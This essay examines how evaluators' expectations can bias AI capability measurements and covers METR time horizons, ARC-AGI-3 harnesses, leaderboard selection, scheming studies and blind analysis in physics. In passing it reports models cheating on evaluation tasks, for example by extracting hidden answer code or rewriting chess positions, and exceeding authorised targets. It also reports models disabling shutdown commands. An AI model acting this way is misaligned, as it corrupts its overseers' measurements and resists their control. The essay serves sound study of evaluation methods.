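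The human times for long tasks are a larger weakness. The revision raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 and uses estimates for the rest. In a January note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, passes on a colleague's warning that if those estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

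In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The program included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow, which tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. The correction reduced recent horizons by up to 20%. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, Opus 4.6 dropped from about 14.5 hours to 12, and METR now estimates a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023. METR found and published an error that had exaggerated the trend it is known for, which counts against the idea that it adjusts results to fit that trend.

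### Horizons beyond the longest task

The assumed S-shape matters most for the strongest models. None of METR's tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, so when a model succeeds at most of the long ones, METR has little data on where its success rate falls to one half. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, tested the effect of the curve in a March 2026 note for the organization. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that should be very easy. Barry changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which can only make it look better, but its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve gives failure on a very short task almost no probability, so a few such failures make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50% success at a longer task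 length.

Barry then tried about a dozen other ways of fitting the same results. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. When he left out the tasks that METR had made public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes, because the model had done unusually well on a handful of the machine-learning tasks he removed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Allowing for errors in the human times might lower the horizon for the full set to about seven and a half hours, but Barry considers this correction very uncertain.

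Most of these changes shorten the horizons of recent models, so METR's original choices seem to favor longer ones. Although someone who wanted to show rapid progress might make such choices, METR introduced the logistic curve in 2025, when the best model had a horizon of about an hour and plenty of tasks were shorter or longer than that. The choice of curve mattered much less then, just as it matters less for refraction at 50°, and became important when models' horizons approached the length of the longest tasks.

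Cheating made the problem much worse in June 2026, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its usual tools. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Sol's horizon depends almost entirely on what one does with these runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
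|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | |

METR's standard rule is to count cheating attempts as failures. This can understate what a model can do, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting them as successes is clearly worse, since it gives Sol credit for work it didn't do. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that discarding them meant throwing away some of the most informative tasks. R&D World quotes METR as saying it did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

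The figure of 270 hours is at least nine times the length of the longest task. It comes from extending the curve far past the last observation, like the 54° that Ptolemy's quadratic gives at 90°. METR did not adjust the data to get this figure or present it as Sol's real horizon. It reported all three results, which let readers see how much the figure depended on one decision.

The decision also depends on detecting cheating. METR flags suspicious runs using keyword searches, language models and manual checks, and several people then review them. Metavert reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. An evaluator who skipped this review because the results fit the trend would count such runs as successes and get longer time horizons.

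### What the critics dispute

Most criticisms of the time horizon concern what METR assumes or how others use the graph. The essay *How to game the METR plot* comes closest to describing distorted data. The best models of 2025 had horizons of between one and four hours, and METR had only 14 tasks in that range. The tasks' topics were public, so a developer could train a model on similar problems and lengthen its horizon, perhaps without meaning to.

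Kwa, one of METR's researchers, answered a similar complaint in a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. He said that METR had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable margins of error, because good tasks are expensive, and he accepts that the small number has since become a problem. When Barry left out the public tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5 to 10%, which offers some reassurance. But this test would not detect a developer who had trained on similar problems, so the objection could still be right.

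A second group of critics doubts that the tasks resemble real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people for sharing the graph to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR largely agrees that this goes too far. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, unlike most jobs, and Kwa notes that time horizons for tasks that involve using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) extended METR's measurements to longer and more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that METR also published a result that complicates this picture: its staff found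 none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For 80% success, he finds that the METR horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's own research work and 41 times as long as Google's. However, he took the METR horizons from an extrapolation that converts scores on a different index into METR's units, not from METR's own measurements. His comparison is therefore a good argument against applying the extrapolated curve to everyday research, but it does not challenge what METR measured.

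Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a more basic difficulty. One degree on a thermometer is always the same amount of warming, but no known scale of AI ability has equal steps, so whether progress looks exponential or steady depends on what one plots. Lewis is right, and METR can therefore conclude that the time humans need for the tasks a model can do has grown exponentially, but not that intelligence has. The same argument applies to critics who see a slowdown in some other score.

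Errors in the human completion times are a more practical concern. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for them. An error that affected all the times alike could raise or lower individual horizons by a factor of 2.3. Including people's failed attempts, which METR ignores, raised horizons by 28 to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

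Suppose a measured horizon grows from 4 minutes to 256 minutes in two years, which is six doublings, or one every four months. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, the real growth is from 2 minutes to 128, which is still six doublings. But if only the long tasks have doubled times, the real growth is from 4 minutes to 128, which is five doublings, or one every 4.8 months. ErnestScribbler could not rule out this uneven error, because METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, and has asked METR for the data to test it.

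### Choosing between rival curves

Fitting several curves to the same results shows how much a conclusion depends on the choice of curve. In 2025, METR did this for its time-horizon trend and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. It rejected a curve that levels off because it saw no sign of slowing. But it acknowledged that the early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential, so small changes in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. Past data alone therefore can't rule out that AI progress will level off, just as readings up to 70° can't rule out Ptolemy's quadratic.

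A curve with more adjustable constants nearly always comes closer to the data it was fitted to, so a fair comparison needs data left out of the fitting. Barry left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest and predicted the results for the missing family. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every model did best. Nguyen and Fithian then improved on that version on all twelve of their measures by allowing a curved relation between human time and difficulty.

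They found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI models. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold and look the same on METR's graph. METR's S-shaped curve sloped through the range from 2 to 30 minutes, where success rates were nearly flat. The problem was visible in the residuals, which are the gaps between the measured success rates and the fitted curve. A run of gaps in the same direction suggests that the curve has the wrong shape, because random gaps would fall on both sides. Publishing residuals lets readers look for such runs, but only if the results are unaltered, and Ptolemy's tables fit the quadratic so exactly that they leave no residuals to examine.

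A similar check casts doubt on a single exponential for the whole period. In its January 2026 revision, METR estimated that time horizons doubled about every 196 days from 2019 onward, every 131 days for models since 2023 and every 89 days for models since 2024. A single exponential would give roughly the same figure for each period. These estimates rest on few models, and anyone who picks the starting date after seeing the graph can make a trend look faster or slower. Still, later results also suggest that growth has sped up. Kwa noted in January 2026 that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the original paper, compared with the 2.4-fold or so expected from one doubling every seven months.

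Analysts can run this kind of test on old data by fitting the curve to earlier models and checking its predictions against later ones. The test works best if they have never seen the later results. Uncertainty grows quickly the further ahead the curve is extended. According to Kwa, one influential forecast of when AI will be able to automate programming ranges from 2028 to 2050, depending on how much the growth of the horizon is assumed to speed up.

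The safest way to keep the answer from influencing the curve is to write down a forecast before the next model comes out. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who now works at METR, published one on 14 January 2026, so she could not quietly adjust it afterwards. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours. Her middle estimate for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Less than two months later, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours and that her forecast already felt much too conservative.

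The forecast is still hard to score. Her middle estimate is above 16 hours, the point at which METR's measurements became unreliable, and GPT-5.6 Sol falls either below her range or far above it, depending on how one counts the cheating. To get a clear answer, a forecaster has to specify the tasks and scoring rules in advance, along with the number.

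## Test settings and judgments when a verdict is expected

Tasks and scoring rules are only two of the choices that can change a score. An evaluator who expects a particular verdict can make choices that favor it at any stage, from collecting the tasks to wording the conclusion, without altering any recorded result.

### From the choice of tasks to the final wording

The evaluator in the earlier example tested whether a model could crash 200 flawed programs. With one attempt at each, the model crashed 84, or 42%. The developer had promised extra protections if the rate reached 50%.

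She first had to choose which programs to collect, and short ones would have given a higher score. A developer who knows the tasks can also train for them. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues prove in a mathematical model that a fixed, published set of tasks gives a developer no reason to improve at anything outside it. They suggest drawing tasks at random from a larger private pool. The developer still learns something about the pool from every round of testing, so the evaluator has to keep adding new kinds of task.

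During elicitation, the next step, she may stop as soon as the number looks right, like a physicist looking for bugs. Too little effort understates what the model can do, while too much can produce a prompt that works only on these 200 programs. *Best Practice*, a guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns of both errors. It advises evaluators to record every round of adjustment, including what they changed, why, and how the result moved. That record would at least show a reader where the evaluator stopped.

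Uneven effort is a bigger problem when a test compares two models. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of the weights of a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. The model's score on 500 competition maths problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. But on 93% of the problems, the unedited model had repeated itself until it reached its output limit. When someone else ran the unedited model with its long "thinking" mode off, the default setting, it scored between 44% and 52%. On a second small model that rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the score only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. Most of the sixfold gain therefore came from testing the original model with poor settings.

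The number of attempts can matter as much as the prompt. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a model has a 20% chance of success on each attempt, it has a 67% chance of passing a test that requires at least one success in five attempts. If the evaluator requires all five to succeed, the chance falls to 0.03%. The first rule suits a test concerned with a determined attacker, and the second suits one concerned with a customer who needs the same task done correctly every day.

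After the run, the evaluator decides what to leave out and what to count. Suppose her code-running tool broke down on 12 programs, all of which the model failed. If she drops them, the score is 84 out of 188, or 44.7%. Suppose also that 8 of the 84 crashes were accidents unrelated to the planted flaw. If she keeps all 200 programs but disallows those 8, the score is 76 out of 200, or 38%. She can defend either score, and both come from the same 200 trials.

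The threshold is also open to interpretation, because the developer's promise may apply to the score itself or to the top of its margin of error. At 42%, the usual 95% range reaches about 49%, so the model stays below the threshold under either reading. At 44.7%, the range reaches about 52%, and the model crosses the threshold under the stricter reading. Her decision about 12 broken trials would then determine whether the developer has to add the protections. She also has to choose how to word the result, since "failed on most programs" and "broke into two programs in five" both describe a score of 42%.

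Readers can rarely reconstruct these choices. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had published a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half the cases. The organisations may have had good reasons for their settings, so these differences don't show that anyone was biased, but they do show how much a score can change without anyone making a mistake.

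### Two scores for one model

Results on ARC-AGI-3 show how large the effect can be. This benchmark consists of simple puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its maker, the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, compares the number of moves a model needs with the number people need. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the foundation's standard set-up and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. The difference came from the harness, the software that shows the model the game, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember.

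The adapted version came about after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in July. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company was "puzzled" by the score because the model had already solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's staff found two handicaps in the harness. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time, and it dropped the oldest moves once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters. After staff turned on one setting that keeps the reasoning and another that summarises a long record, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

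The repair was sound, but the checking was one-sided because a low score prompted it. OpenAI mentions an earlier case in which a disappointing result on a public benchmark led it to find the same kind of fault.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted most of OpenAI's argument. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he separates harnesses built to beat the benchmark, which he rules out, from general settings that every customer can use. He admits that different settings for different companies make comparison harder, and thinks this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize ran it both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

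| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

One model on one benchmark thus has scores from 17.5% to 99.9%. OpenAI announced the 99.9%, the best of the six adapted runs. The adapted run at maximum effort scored 98.6%, so picking the best effort level added about one point. Changing the harness raised the best score by 37 points, and the adapted run was also cheaper.

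Both harnesses give valid results, but they measure different things. The standard one shows how models compare when each has the same bare interface and must decide what to write down. The adapted one shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it, which is closer to what a customer gets. The ranking can depend on which harness is used. On the standard harness, Faisal puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first with 81.2%, well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. In ARC Prize's *Results*, a table whose top scores evidently come from adapted harnesses, GPT-6.2 has 100% and Fable 5.2 has 97.7%, so either company could truthfully claim first place.

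Comparing scores across the two columns is a common error. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% on an adapted harness with Sol's 7.8% on the standard one. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a remarkable improvement.

### Developers who expect a high score

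A company about to launch a model expects it to do well, and usually has many results to choose from. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the charts in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6.2 are "as always somewhat selected". OpenAI also published the other results, so the selection affected only what readers saw first.

Selection does more harm when the other results stay private. Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard that rates models by the votes of people who put a question to two unnamed models and choose the better answer. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues showed that its operator, LMArena, had let a few large companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4.

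Testing many versions raises the best score even if all are equally good. If each version's rating has a random error of 10 points, the highest of ten ratings will be about 15 points too high on average, and the highest of 27 about 20 points too high. Singh's team submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, and the ratings differed by 17 points.

LMArena replied that private testing helps developers learn which version people like best, and that a company that submits fewer models is not treated unfairly. It saw no sense in listing models that the public could not use, and it disputed some of the study's figures and its simulation. The first point is a good one, because if the versions really differ, the winner is probably better than the rest, and finding it is ordinary product development. But part of the winner's lead will still be luck, unless the published rating uses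 only votes cast after the company made its choice. A reader who sees one rating also can't tell whether it is the best of 27 or the only one.

Meta earned a place near the top of the leaderboard with an experimental version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation. The version it released to the public later ranked far lower. According to TNW, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said the company had fudged the results. Public evidence rarely comes closer to proof than a statement like this from someone who worked at the company.

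The launch of GPT-6 Astra is a more typical case. TNW reports that a *Fortune* reporter compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement and found that five figures had changed after publication. Astra's listed rate of made-up statements went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The mathematics benchmark score listed for a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. Two other Anthropic scores went up.

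Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford called the practice "benchmaxxing", meaning rerunning a test under different conditions until the score improves. OpenAI replied that most evaluation scores vary by a few points depending on the settings and the run. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, which supplies training and test data, said that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch and suggested that developers should explain any later revision. Hurried corrections would produce the same pattern of changes as a search for better numbers, though the return to 4.2% looks more like a correction. Only a complete list of the runs could show which occurred. The incentive and opportunity to favour a high score are well documented, but outsiders can seldom prove that either changed a particular figure.

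### Developers who expect to stay below a threshold

The incentive reverses when a high score would oblige a developer to add protections or delay a release. The easiest way to get a low score is then to end capability elicitation early.

In February 2026, Anthropic released its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the tests it ran before releasing the model. The result was close on one of Anthropic's thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic had written this threshold down in advance and attached numerical cut-offs to several tests. In one test, the model rewrites a program to run faster, and the cut-off is a 300-fold speed-up, which counts as equal to 40 hours of an expert's work. Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold with a new set of supporting tools, but less than half that in Anthropic's standard set-up, which put it below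 the cut-off.

Anthropic reported both figures. It concluded that most of the automated tests could no longer rule out that Opus 4.6 had reached the threshold. It based its verdict mainly on a survey of its own staff. None of the 16 people surveyed thought that better tools could make the model able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

This broke no rule. A model that can't speed up a program clearly can't replace a researcher, but one that can may still lack much else that the job requires. The cut-offs were meant only to rule out that a model could replace a researcher, not to show that it could. Even so, once the scores were no longer reassuring, the decision passed to employees of the company that wanted to release the model, who presumably knew the consequences of each answer.

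People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. Their mistake made AI look more capable than it was, so errors in a staff survey won't necessarily favor the verdict that suits the employer. The direction of the survey's error is unknown, and sixteen answers from one company aren't enough to determine it.

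Anthropic partly avoided the problem in another way. It had already promised that every model more capable than Opus 4.5, the predecessor of Opus 4.6, would get the kind of risk report required for models that cross the threshold. In the report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic judged the risk that the model would sabotage people's work to be very low but not negligible. That conclusion was also a judgment, based on an argument that drew on many tests, and no single score could have overturned it. But because Anthropic had committed to writing the report either way, less depended on whether the model crossed the threshold.

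OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, also from February 2026, shows staff deciding against the convenient answer. Under rules OpenAI published the year before, a model reaches the "High" level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate a complete attack on a reasonably well-defended target. The company said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this but could not rule it out, so it treated the model as High and applied the matching safeguards. The definition didn't specify a test score that would settle the question, so staff had to use their judgment. A company that wanted the lower rating could truthfully have written that the evidence fell short.

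OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement from September, describes a new test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task will go beyond what it has permission to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI built the test in response to an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, so it knew which fault it was looking for before it tested Astra. The test is a fair check on whether that fault is gone. It is weaker support for the announcement's broader claim that Astra is OpenAI's "most aligned model", because a company is most likely to do well on the fault it has just worked to remove. A result of 0% also has a margin of error, since a model that misbehaves in none of 100 trials could still have a true rate as high as about 3%.

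### Researchers who expect to find scheming

Safety researchers often expect the worst of a model, and some of their colleagues think this has affected their results. An AI system is scheming when it covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers do not want. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), by a team at the UK AI Security Institute, compares studies of scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

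Washoe, a chimpanzee and the most famous of the signing apes, learned 132 signs of American Sign Language. Her trainers, Allen and Beatrix Gardner, raised her like a child. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Researchers in the field tended to note down the most impressive signs without asking how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace at first believed that apes could learn language. He recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found from the videos that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Nim's longest "sentence" was sixteen signs, nearly all of them "give", "orange", "eat", "me" and "you" in no particular order. After Terrace published his results, the field lost its funding.

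Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in the work on scheming. GPT-4 had a researcher's help in the widely repeated story that it hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that he would solve a visual puzzle for it. The researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model, and the full exchange is not public. Other studies lack a useful control. In one, researchers told models to answer dangerous questions wrongly and found that they did. This shows that a model can hide its abilities, but a model that simply follows instructions would be expected to do the same.

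Scoring rules can also favour the expected answer. In a study of models playing chess against a strong program, the researchers counted some unexpected moves as attempts to cheat because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, but it might also just be playing badly. Summerfield and colleagues accept the finding for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, but are more doubtful about DeepSeek's R1, which did so in 8%.

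They also object to scenarios that combine conflicting instructions with a sinister story. A model told both to finish its work at all costs and to shut itself down will sometimes disobey the second order, which alarms readers. The team suggests testing the same conflict with a harmless story, in which a model has to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. If the model wavers just as often, the sinister story has no effect on its behavior.

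As for motive, they note that a small, close-knit group wrote most of the papers, and that its members sincerely believe very powerful AI may come soon. They do not show that this belief changed any particular result. Much like the case against the developers, their case against the scheming studies gives strong evidence of opportunity and incentive but little proof that either affected the results.

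A control helped show that ambiguous instructions explained part, but not all, of a finding that AI models resist shutdown. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, had reported that models sometimes disabled a shutdown command so that they could finish a set of maths problems. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were ambiguous. In July 2025 they reran the experiment with an added statement that obeying the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, and the models they tested stopped resisting. Palisade then ran a larger series of trials, in which several newer models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, still sometimes interfered with the shutdown after explicit instructions not to.

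Defenders of scheming research can also reply that many of the studies claim only to show that a behaviour is possible. One of the papers that Summerfield and colleagues criticise describes its single example as an "existence proof". A contrived scenario is enough to show that a behaviour is possible, and a researcher who searches only for bad behaviour is doing what a safety team hired her to do. The problem arises when others cite her finding as evidence of how often models behave this way.

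The comparison with apes is unfair in one respect, because AI trials are easier to repeat. Unlike a trainer's passing gesture, a prompt is text, and a sceptic who has it and access to the same model can change one sentence and run the trial a thousand times. Rajamanoharan and Nanda needed little more than that. Summerfield and colleagues credit the field with high standards for releasing data and code, but nobody can rerun a trial whose prompts are still private, as their criticism of the TaskRabbit story shows.

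## Hiding the answer until the analysis is fixed

An evaluator can steer a result toward the answer she expects only if she can see the result as she works. Many physicists therefore use blind analysis, in which they fix every step before they see the answer. Klein and Roodman's review *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, which contains their plots of past measurements, describes several ways to do this.

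### A secret angle and a secret constant

In 1932 the physicist Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. To calculate it he needed the exact angle between his electron source and his detector. He asked his machinist to make the angle close to 340° but not to thim exactly what it was. Dunnington could see all his other readings and work out every correction, but he couldn't calculate the ratio. He measured the angle only when he had finished the analysis and was ready to publish. According to Roodman, the ratio was proportional to the angle, so an uncertainty of one degree in the angle made the ratio uncertain by about 0.3%. Dunnington warned that it is easy to "unconsciously work toward a certain value", for instance by looking for corrections that move the result closer to it.

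A group at Irvine in California did something similar in 1985, when it tested whether gravity weakens with the square of the distance. The physicists wanted to detect deviations as small as one part in 10,000, but they deliberately knew one of their test masses only to within 1%, while someone outside the group kept the exact figure. After learning the exact mass, they improved the analysis further, but they also published the result they had obtained blind.

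Most modern experiments are too complicated to hide the answer behind one missing measurement, so physicists have a computer disguise it. KTeV, an experiment on particles called kaons, measured a slight difference between matter and antimatter. Its program displayed this instead of the true result:

displayed value = ±(true value) + *C*

The program chose the sign and the constant *C* at random and kept both secret. Suppose the actual result is 20, the sign is minus and *C* is 35, so the program displays 15. If a correction raises the actual result to 22, the display falls to 13. The physicists can see how much the correction changes the result, but not whether it brings the result closer to the value they expect. They can also see the margin of error and how well the fit matches the data. KTeV revealed its answer a week before announcing it, but had to stop hiding the sign earlier to assess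 all its systematic errors, which are faults that push readings in one direction.

The Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab measured the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. It hid the result with both a physical secret and a computed one. *Status of the Fermilab Muon g-2 Experiment* (2022) reports that the main clock ran at a slightly wrong rate, with a secret error in the range of 25 parts per million. Only two people, both outside the collaboration, knew the real frequency. Each team of analysts also had its own secret constant. According to *Measurement of the anomalous precession frequency of the muon* (2021), the teams switched to a shared constant once they had all finished, so they could compare results without learning the answer. They removed the shared constant and corrected the clock only after deciding to publish. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive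 Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) gives the final precision as 0.127 parts per million, so the clock's error could be about 200 times as large as the uncertainty in the result.

### A closed box and a spoiled count

Physicists who are looking for a rare event can hide the part of the data where it would appear. Around 1990, the E791 experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory searched for kaons decaying into a muon and an electron, a decay not expected under accepted theory. The physicists knew what mass and momentum to look for and hid that region of the data, known as the signal box. They used the events outside the box to write rules for rejecting false signals and to estimate how many would remain inside. When they then opened the box, it was empty, which let them set an upper limit on how often the decay occurs.

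Klein and Roodman calculate how little bias could fill such a box. Suppose it holds 2,500 false signals, and the physicists apply ten rules that should each keep 90% of them. About 870 should survive, give or take 30. If the physicists can see inside while they adjust the rules, and each rule ends up keeping 1% more than it should, about 960 survive. The extra 90 put the count three standard deviations above what was expected, which looks like a discovery.

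Opening the box can also reveal false signals that an obvious rule would have removed if anyone had remembered to include it. Klein and Roodman allow physicists either to count these events as background or to add the missing rule, provided they report the change and account for its effect on the statistics. They do not allow adjusting a rule to remove or save a particular event, because nearly every event has something unusual that could serve as an excuse.

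Neither a secret constant nor a closed box works well when the answer is a count of events that the physicists have to study closely. At the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada, physicists were counting neutrons released by neutrinos from the sun. To hide the true count, they let an unknown number of neutrons from cosmic rays into the data and removed an unknown share, between 20 and 40%, of all the events. If they had only added neutrons, they would have known that the true count was lower than the one they saw, and if that one already looked low, they might have gone searching for missing events. They restored the data shortly before publication and got 4.90 million neutrinos per square centimetre per second. Their earlier, separate measurement had given 5.09 million, well within the margins of error. The agreement is more convincing because the analysts could not have steered their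 result toward the earlier one.

### The Big Dog

Organisers can also plant a false signal and see whether the analysts find it. LIGO, which operates two gravitational-wave detectors in the United States, did this with its European partner Virgo in 2010, five years before anyone detected a real gravitational wave. A few members were allowed to secretly add any number of false signals, including none. They put the details in a sealed envelope. The analysts could see all the data and knew it might contain false signals.

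On 16 September a strong signal appeared, apparently from the constellation Canis Major, and the scientists named it the Big Dog. According to LIGO, they alerted telescopes, spent months looking for faults, and calculated that noise would imitate such a signal only once in 7,000 years. They wrote a paper announcing the discovery, and both collaborations voted unanimously that it was ready. In March 2011, in front of 300 people, they opened the envelope and learned that the signal had been planted.

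The exercise also revealed that the organisers had used old software with two bugs. They had meant to simulate a black hole and a neutron star, but because of the bugs the analysts identified two black holes and placed them in the wrong part of the sky. When the analysts allowed for the bugs, they recovered the right values.

This was a known-answer test, a trial in which the organisers know the right result and the analysts do not. It also worked against expectation bias in ordinary analysis. Because the signal could be either real or planted, both the scientists who hoped for a Nobel prize and those who assumed it was a plant had a reason to doubt what they believed. A presentation by LIGO (2017) calls this the genius of the method.

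### BABAR and the costs of blinding

BABAR, an experiment at Stanford, compared particles called B mesons with their antimatter counterparts. Earlier work suggested that the quantity it measured should be about 0.7. The physicists hid their result with a secret constant, but they also had to inspect graphs of when the particles decayed, and anyone could judge the size of the difference by looking at the two curves. They therefore reversed one curve in time and shifted both by a secret amount. Later they found that they could do their checks with a single graph of both kinds of particle combined, in which the difference cancels out.

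Roodman recalls that the BABAR collaboration had reservations about blind analysis at first, but that it became the standard method. BABAR's physicists presented their work to colleagues while the result was still hidden, made the changes the reviewers asked for, and revealed the result when the reviewers were satisfied. The reviewers therefore had to judge the method before they knew whether they liked the result. Roodman helped design BABAR's blinding, so he is not a neutral source, and he doesn't compare its blind results with any non-blind ones.

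One objection is that blinding makes systematic errors harder to find. A wildly implausible result is a warning that something is broken, and a physicist who sees only a disguised number misses that warning. Peiris (2014), in *Considerations in the Interpretation of Cosmological Anomalies*, replies that the value of a measurement contains no information about whether it is correct. That goes too far, for the same reason as Roodman's similar claim. A better reply is that blinding only delays the warning. The physicist will see the implausible number when she unmasks it, and can then look for the fault and report that she did so.

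Physicists disagree about whether the corrected result still counts as blind. Junk and Lyons (2021), in *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results*, say that a procedure is fully blind only if the collaboration accepts the unmasked result without changing any step. Klein and Roodman see no reason to publish a result that everyone knows is wrong. The lecture notes *Blind Analyses* call for physicists to commit in advance to publishing what they find, but do not forbid them to correct mistakes. The Irvine group seems to have found the best solution. It published both the blind result and the improved one, so readers could see what had changed after the reveal.

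A more serious objection is that blinding can hide something nobody expected. Richter's group missed its pion decays even without blinding, which would have made that mistake even easier. Researchers usually respond by unblinding a small part of the data first, exploring it, and leaving it out of the final result. LIGO did this with 10% of its data in a search for short bursts of gravitational waves. Richter would probably have seen his signal in a sample of that size, because it was about a hundred times stronger than the published limit allowed. This method is much less useful for rare problems. If the full data contain five false signals of some unforeseen kind, a random 10% sample has a 59% chance of containing none of them.

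Blinding also takes time, though Klein and Roodman say it has slowed work only because analysts check more carefully before they unmask the result. It doesn't help with a faulty instrument, and it relies on people not to peek. Klein and Roodman also say that none of their methods works when a person has to inspect each event and decide whether to keep it. AI evaluators often do this when they read transcripts.

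### A blind test of an AI model

In the test from the earlier examples, a model tries to crash 200 flawed programs, and the developer must add protections if the model succeeds on half. Running this test blind would require a custodian, someone who takes no part in the analysis and has no stake in the outcome.

1. The custodian runs the new model and two older ones on all 200 programs, with the same tools and limits. Earlier tests gave the older models 31% and 58%. If the prompts need tuning, each model gets the same amount of it, on separate programs.
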